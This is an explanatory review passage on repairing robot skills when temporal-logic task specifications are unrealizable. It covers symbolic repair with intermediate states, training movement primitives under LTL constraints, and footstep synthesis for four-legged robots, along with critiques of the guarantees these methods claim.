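*Learning What's Missing*, an ICML 2026 paper, presents Predicate Bridge Discovery, a method in which an agent identifies and learns the skill it lacks. The agent translates an instruction into a program of predicates, which are symbols such as "the door is open". It reasons forward from the current state to find which predicates it can achieve, and backward from the goal to find which ones it needs. If the two sets don't connect, the agent tries to learn a skill that achieves the smallest missing predicate between them. It adds the skill to its library only after the skill reliably achieves its effect in different instances.

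The authors tested the method in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and MiniHack, a set of tasks based on a dungeon-exploration game. They report that it consistently turned failures into useful new skills and helped the agent with objects and tasks it had not encountered. Unlike Pacheck's algorithms, the method goes on to learn a working skill. However, the abstract contains no formal guarantee, and the method accepts a skill after repeated successes, which is weaker evidence than a proof covering every outcome in a model.

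Learning from failures also depends on interpreting them correctly. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a robot whose gripper closed before it reached a drawer handle. The software agent controlling the robot concluded that a mechanical stop was holding the drawer shut and kept trying variations of the same approach. After receiving an event log showing that the gripper had closed on nothing, the agent changed how the gripper met the handle and completed the task.

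## Making the suggested skill physically possible

The repair methods described so far represent a skill only by where it starts and where it ends. In an example from Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, a table-setting robot must not carry drinks over electronics. If a skill picks up a glass on one side of the electronics and sets it down on the other, neither its start nor its end breaks the rule. Synthesis would therefore accept the skill, even though the glass passes over the electronics on the way. In their last paper, they add the intermediate states to the logic, then try to turn each suggested skill into a motion the robot can execute.

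### States along the way

An intermediate state is a state the world passes through while a skill runs. To find these states, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit run each skill several times and record which symbols become true and in what order. They take the symbols and their groundings as given.

Their main example is the grid of nine squares, with columns x₀, x₁ and x₂ from left to right and rows y₀, y₁ and y₂ from bottom to top. A skill called L2R moves a point along the bottom row and then up the right-hand column:

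(x₀, y₀) → (x₁, y₀) → (x₂, y₀) → (x₂, y₁) → (x₂, y₂)

Each step of the skill gets its own formula. The second step, for example, is

□((L2R ∧ x₁ ∧ y₀) → ○(x₂ ∧ y₀))

leaving out the clauses that make all the other symbols false. If the recordings show a skill branching, the right-hand side lists every state that can come next. These formulas are assumptions about the environment. The robot has two requirements of its own: it may start L2R only in the bottom left square, and once L2R is running it must continue until the point reaches the top right. Without the second requirement, a strategy could avoid a forbidden square by stopping the skill just before it.

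A safety rule now applies to every square on the path. The new encoding also helps with goals, because a robot that has to visit the centre can do so on its way somewhere else. But the model treats intermediate states as impossible if they never appeared in the recordings, just as it does with outcomes.

### From suggestion to motion and back

Suppose the point must visit the top right and bottom left squares again and again, and must never enter the bottom right:

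□◇(x₂ ∧ y₂) ∧ □◇(x₀ ∧ y₀) ∧ □¬(x₂ ∧ y₀)

A second skill, R2L, brings the point back to the bottom left. The task is unrealizable because L2R crosses the forbidden square and the robot has no other way to reach the top right. The repair process then works as follows:

1. Symbolic repair suggests a changed version of an existing skill. It can relax a precondition or change a postcondition at any step along the path.
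2. Software trains a new motion to pass through the suggested states while staying close to the original motion.
3. The software samples trajectories from the new motion and checks that more than 90% of them pass through the right states in the right order. It also checks that the robot can follow them.
4. If the motion passes, the new skill joins the old ones and synthesis runs again. If it fails, the software works out which steps went wrong, forbids the repair algorithm from suggesting them again for that skill, and returns to step 1.

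All of this happens before the robot starts work. The bans restrict only the repair algorithm and are not part of the task. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit illustrate them with a diagonal step from the centre to the top right:

□¬(x₁ ∧ y₁ ∧ skill ∧ ○(x₂ ∧ y₂))

A continuous path could make this step only by passing exactly through the corner where four squares meet, because any other path would enter a neighbouring square first.

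For the nine-squares task, the first two suggestions failed because too few of the trained trajectories kept to the suggested squares. After the software had banned the steps that failed, the algorithm suggested a path through the centre:

(x₀, y₀) → (x₁, y₀) → (x₁, y₁) → (x₂, y₁) → (x₂, y₂)

The algorithm can reach this suggestion in two changes. It first looks for steps of L2R that lead to a winning state and finds the one from the forbidden square up to (x₂, y₁). It moves the start of that step to the centre and adds a step from (x₁, y₀) to the centre so the skill can get there. L2R can now go from (x₁, y₀) either to the centre or to the forbidden square. An adversarial environment would choose the forbidden square, so the second change removes the step that leads there. The algorithm chooses at random among the allowed changes, so another run could produce a different repair.

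This time, enough of the trained trajectories followed the suggested squares. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit assume that the simulated point can follow any trajectory, so they didn't need to check the trajectories further. The robot can complete the task by alternating between the new version of L2R and the original R2L.

### Training a motion to obey a formula

The training in step 2 uses a method that Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) introduced in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*. A person demonstrates a movement and then adds rules in LTL that the demonstration did not follow. The method represents the movement as a dynamic movement primitive, an equation that pulls the robot's hand towards a goal like a damped spring while an extra term bends the path:

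ÿ = α(β(g − y) − ẏ) + f

Here y is the position of the hand, g is the goal, and α and β are constants. The term f is a weighted combination of bump-shaped functions whose weights determine the shape of the path. A neural network takes the start, the goal and the positions of any relevant objects, and outputs the weights, so the same network can produce a path for each new start and goal.

Training minimizes the sum

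L = L_imitation + η · L_constraint

The imitation loss is the mean squared distance between the new path and the demonstrated one. The constraint loss measures how badly the path breaks the formula. For a comparison a ≤ b, it is max(a − b, 0). "And" and "always" take the largest loss among their parts, while "or" and "eventually" take the smallest. Innes and Ramamoorthy use smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum so that the network can learn by gradient descent.

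Pacheck and Kress-Gazit set η to 50 and train each network for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. If the rule is □(x ≤ 2) and a path reaches a maximum of x = 2.3, the constraint loss is 0.3, which adds 50 × 0.3 = 15 to the total loss. A path that lies 0.3 away from the demonstration at every point adds only 0.09.

A constraint loss of zero means that the path satisfies the formula for the start, goal and object positions used to compute it, so any guarantee covers only the training inputs, as Innes and Ramamoorthy note. To make the network more reliable on other inputs, they search close to each training example for the input whose path breaks the rule most badly, and train on that. In an obstacle-avoidance test with 20 unseen inputs, the average constraint loss was 0.061 without the rule, 0.027 when they trained with the rule, and 0.019 when they added the search. The search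 reduced the loss on all four test tasks, but never to zero.

In one of their experiments, a PR-2, a two-armed research robot, pours rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The demonstrator had tended to tip the cup too early, so Innes and Ramamoorthy added a rule that the cup must be upright if it is far from the container. The trained robot satisfied the rule mainly by bringing the cup to the container sooner, so that the rule no longer applied. Unlike the do-nothing repair for Baxter's plates, this was a good way to do the task.

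### Demonstrations on two robots

In the first demonstration, Baxter has to move a block back and forth across a table without passing through the region around a phone in the middle. The symbols describe seven regions, with two on each side of the table (lower and upper) and three between them (front, middle and back). The skill L2R breaks the rule because it lifts the block and carries it through the middle before putting it down on the other side. R2L already goes through the front.

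The first suggestion was to carry the block behind the phone, on the side nearer the robot. Training produced a suitable path for the block. The software then computed the joint angles Baxter would need at each point. These showed that the arm would collide with the torso, so the software banned the steps into and out of the region behind the phone. The next suggestion, to carry the block in front of the phone, passed both checks, and Baxter completed the task with the new skill.

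The second demonstration uses a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, on patrol. It must keep visiting areas A and D, and also visit E or F depending on an input from a person:

□◇(person → E) ∧ □◇(¬person → F)

E and F are small squares inside a larger area, B, and the original skills do not let the robot choose reliably between them. The first suggestion changed two skills. One change made skill-0 always end in E, and training succeeded. The other made skill-2 always pass through F and never through E, but the trained motion did not meet the 90% threshold. The next suggestion was a second version of skill-0 that always ends in F. Training succeeded again, and with both new versions of skill-0 the Jackal could respond to the person.

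These two goals force the robot to visit E or F only if the input eventually stops changing. If the person keeps switching the input on and off forever, each implication is true again and again even if the robot never visits either region.

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit's 2022 manuscript presents these as demonstrations and reports no success rates over repeated trials. The demonstrations show that the process can find repairs that work on physical robots, but not how reliably the repaired robots complete their tasks.

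### Is the repaired robot guaranteed to succeed?

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit write that after the repair "we can guarantee the robot will accomplish the desired task". As with any synthesized controller, that guarantee applies only to the symbolic model, and the 90% threshold allows almost one in ten sampled trajectories to depart from that model.

Suppose a skill succeeds in 90% of its runs and the runs are independent. The chance of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The nine-squares task never ends, so at that rate the robot would almost certainly fail at some point. An accepted skill may be much more reliable than the threshold requires, but showing this takes many samples. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of trajectories fail, an engineer would need to sample about 300 trajectories without a failure.

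Failures also may not be independent. If they are concentrated around certain start and end points, a robot may fail every time or never, depending on which starting point it keeps returning to. Some failures would be harmless, such as touching an empty square outside the suggested path, but others could take the point through the forbidden square. In both cases an assumption in the specification is false, so the proof no longer applies.

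The check can also miss a violation between sampled points. Each simulated trajectory has 50 points, roughly 0.08 of a square's width apart on a path about four squares long. A trajectory could therefore clip the corner of a forbidden square without any of its points landing inside.

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit do not describe checking each trajectory during execution. When the Jackal runs a skill, the software picks a random end point within the postcondition, generates a path from the robot's current position, and sends the robot along it. The robot could check the path before following it, since the movement primitive computes the whole path in advance and the formula for checking it already exists.

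Adding the check would turn many safety violations into short delays, because the software could pick another end point and try again if a path failed. But from some positions, there might be no end point that gives an acceptable path. The robot would then be safe but stuck, and would fail its liveness requirements. To rule this out, the skill's precondition would have to include only starting positions that always work, and the robot's other skills would have to end in those positions. Even then, the check would not cover errors in following the planned path.

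The process can also make the opposite mistake and reject a skill that the robot could perform, because training can fail even when a motion is possible. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit assume that the Jackal can follow any sequence of waypoints, so it could very probably have driven through F while avoiding E. They say only that they could not train a suitable motion with their chosen weight and number of epochs. The process still bans the failed steps from later suggestions. The Jackal had another repair available, but if a task had only one workable repair, the ban could make the process end without finding it.

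### Footsteps for four-legged robots

Optimization can provide stronger evidence that a motion is impossible. In *Physically-Feasible Reactive Synthesis for Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion via Trajectory Optimization and Symbolic Repair* (2025), Zhou, Meng and colleagues use it to plan footsteps for four-legged robots. Ziyi Zhou and Ye Zhao work at Georgia Tech, and Qian Meng and Kress-Gazit at Cornell. Their system divides the ground around the robot into a grid of 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 cells and gives each cell a terrain type, such as flat ground, sparse stepping stones or a gap. A skill moves the robot to a neighbouring cell, and its precondition includes the terrain.

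To test a skill, the system solves a mixed-integer convex program. Continuous variables describe the motion of the body and feet and the forces on the feet, while variables that can only be 0 or 1 determine which patch of ground each foot lands on. Any solution is a motion that satisfies every constraint in the model. If no solution exists, the solver can prove it, whereas a neural network's failure to learn a skill doesn't prove that the skill is impossible. These results apply to a simplified robot, however, because the model treats the body as a single rigid block and separates its rotation from the forces on the feet.

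The system first tests skills with two trotting gaits. If these are not enough to reach a goal, Pacheck and Kress-Gazit's symbolic repair suggests new skills. The system then solves a harder version of the program in which the solver also decides when each foot touches the ground, allowing it to discover leaps. Finding a new gait takes 27 seconds on average and up to 146 seconds, so the system saves time by testing only the skills that repair suggests. The scenario with the most terrain types, a mat of steel reinforcing bars (rebar), had 784 possible skills. On the smaller grid, the robot started with 20 of these and repair added 29.

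Across eight combinations of terrain and grid size, the system found strategies for 93.4% of the pairs of terrain and goal. In the rest, obstacles blocked the goal or the robot could not physically reach it. Repair can also run while the robot is walking. In one simulation, the robot came to a gap that Zhou and colleagues had left out of its preparation, and the system took 12.4 seconds to find a way across. Computing the leap took almost all of that time, while symbolic repair took only 0.18 seconds.

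Before each move, the system solves the program again for the terrain the robot has actually encountered, and lets the robot move only if it finds a solution. Pacheck and Kress-Gazit's process lacks this kind of check. If the solver fails, the system bans that move and looks for another strategy. In two simulated cases this took about a tenth of a second, because the robot's existing skills were enough for a detour.

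The 2025 conference paper reports only simulations. An extended version, *Physically-Feasible Reactive Synthesis for Terrain-Adaptive Locomotion* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2025), adds tests on two physical robots. A Unitree Go2 leapt over a gap about 30 cm wide. When a SkyMul Chotu, a robot built for tying rebar, met an obstacle that was absent during preparation, the system planned a detour within 0.05 seconds.

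Solving for the footsteps was slower. Each move across the rebar lasts 2.25 seconds, but in the three rebar tests the solver averaged 6.5 to 9.1 seconds per move and took 19 seconds in the worst case. The robot stands still when the solver takes longer than the move.

The waiting also matters for a comparison with a simpler planner, which places each foot on the nearest suitable bar. On a mat with gaps of up to 48 cm, the new system detoured around the widest part, while the robot using the simpler planner slipped and got caught in the bars. Zhou and colleagues had tuned the simpler planner to cross successfully at 0.1 metres per second, but ran this test at 0.2 to match their own robot's speed during a move. With the average solving time of 7.4 seconds included, their robot covered about 0.06 metres per second. The test therefore shows that the new system avoided terrain where the simpler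 planner failed at the higher speed, but not that it crosses more safely at the same overall pace.

The symbolic guarantee also depends on how the system classifies the terrain into types, which an expert has to define. The specification assumes that the terrain and the goal stay the same while a strategy is running, so the system needs a new strategy if either changes. In a journal manuscript, Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) compare their approach with walking policies trained by reinforcement learning. They say that their guarantees hold "at the symbolic level" and that the optimization certifies physical feasibility, and they acknowledge that their system generalizes less well than the learned policies.
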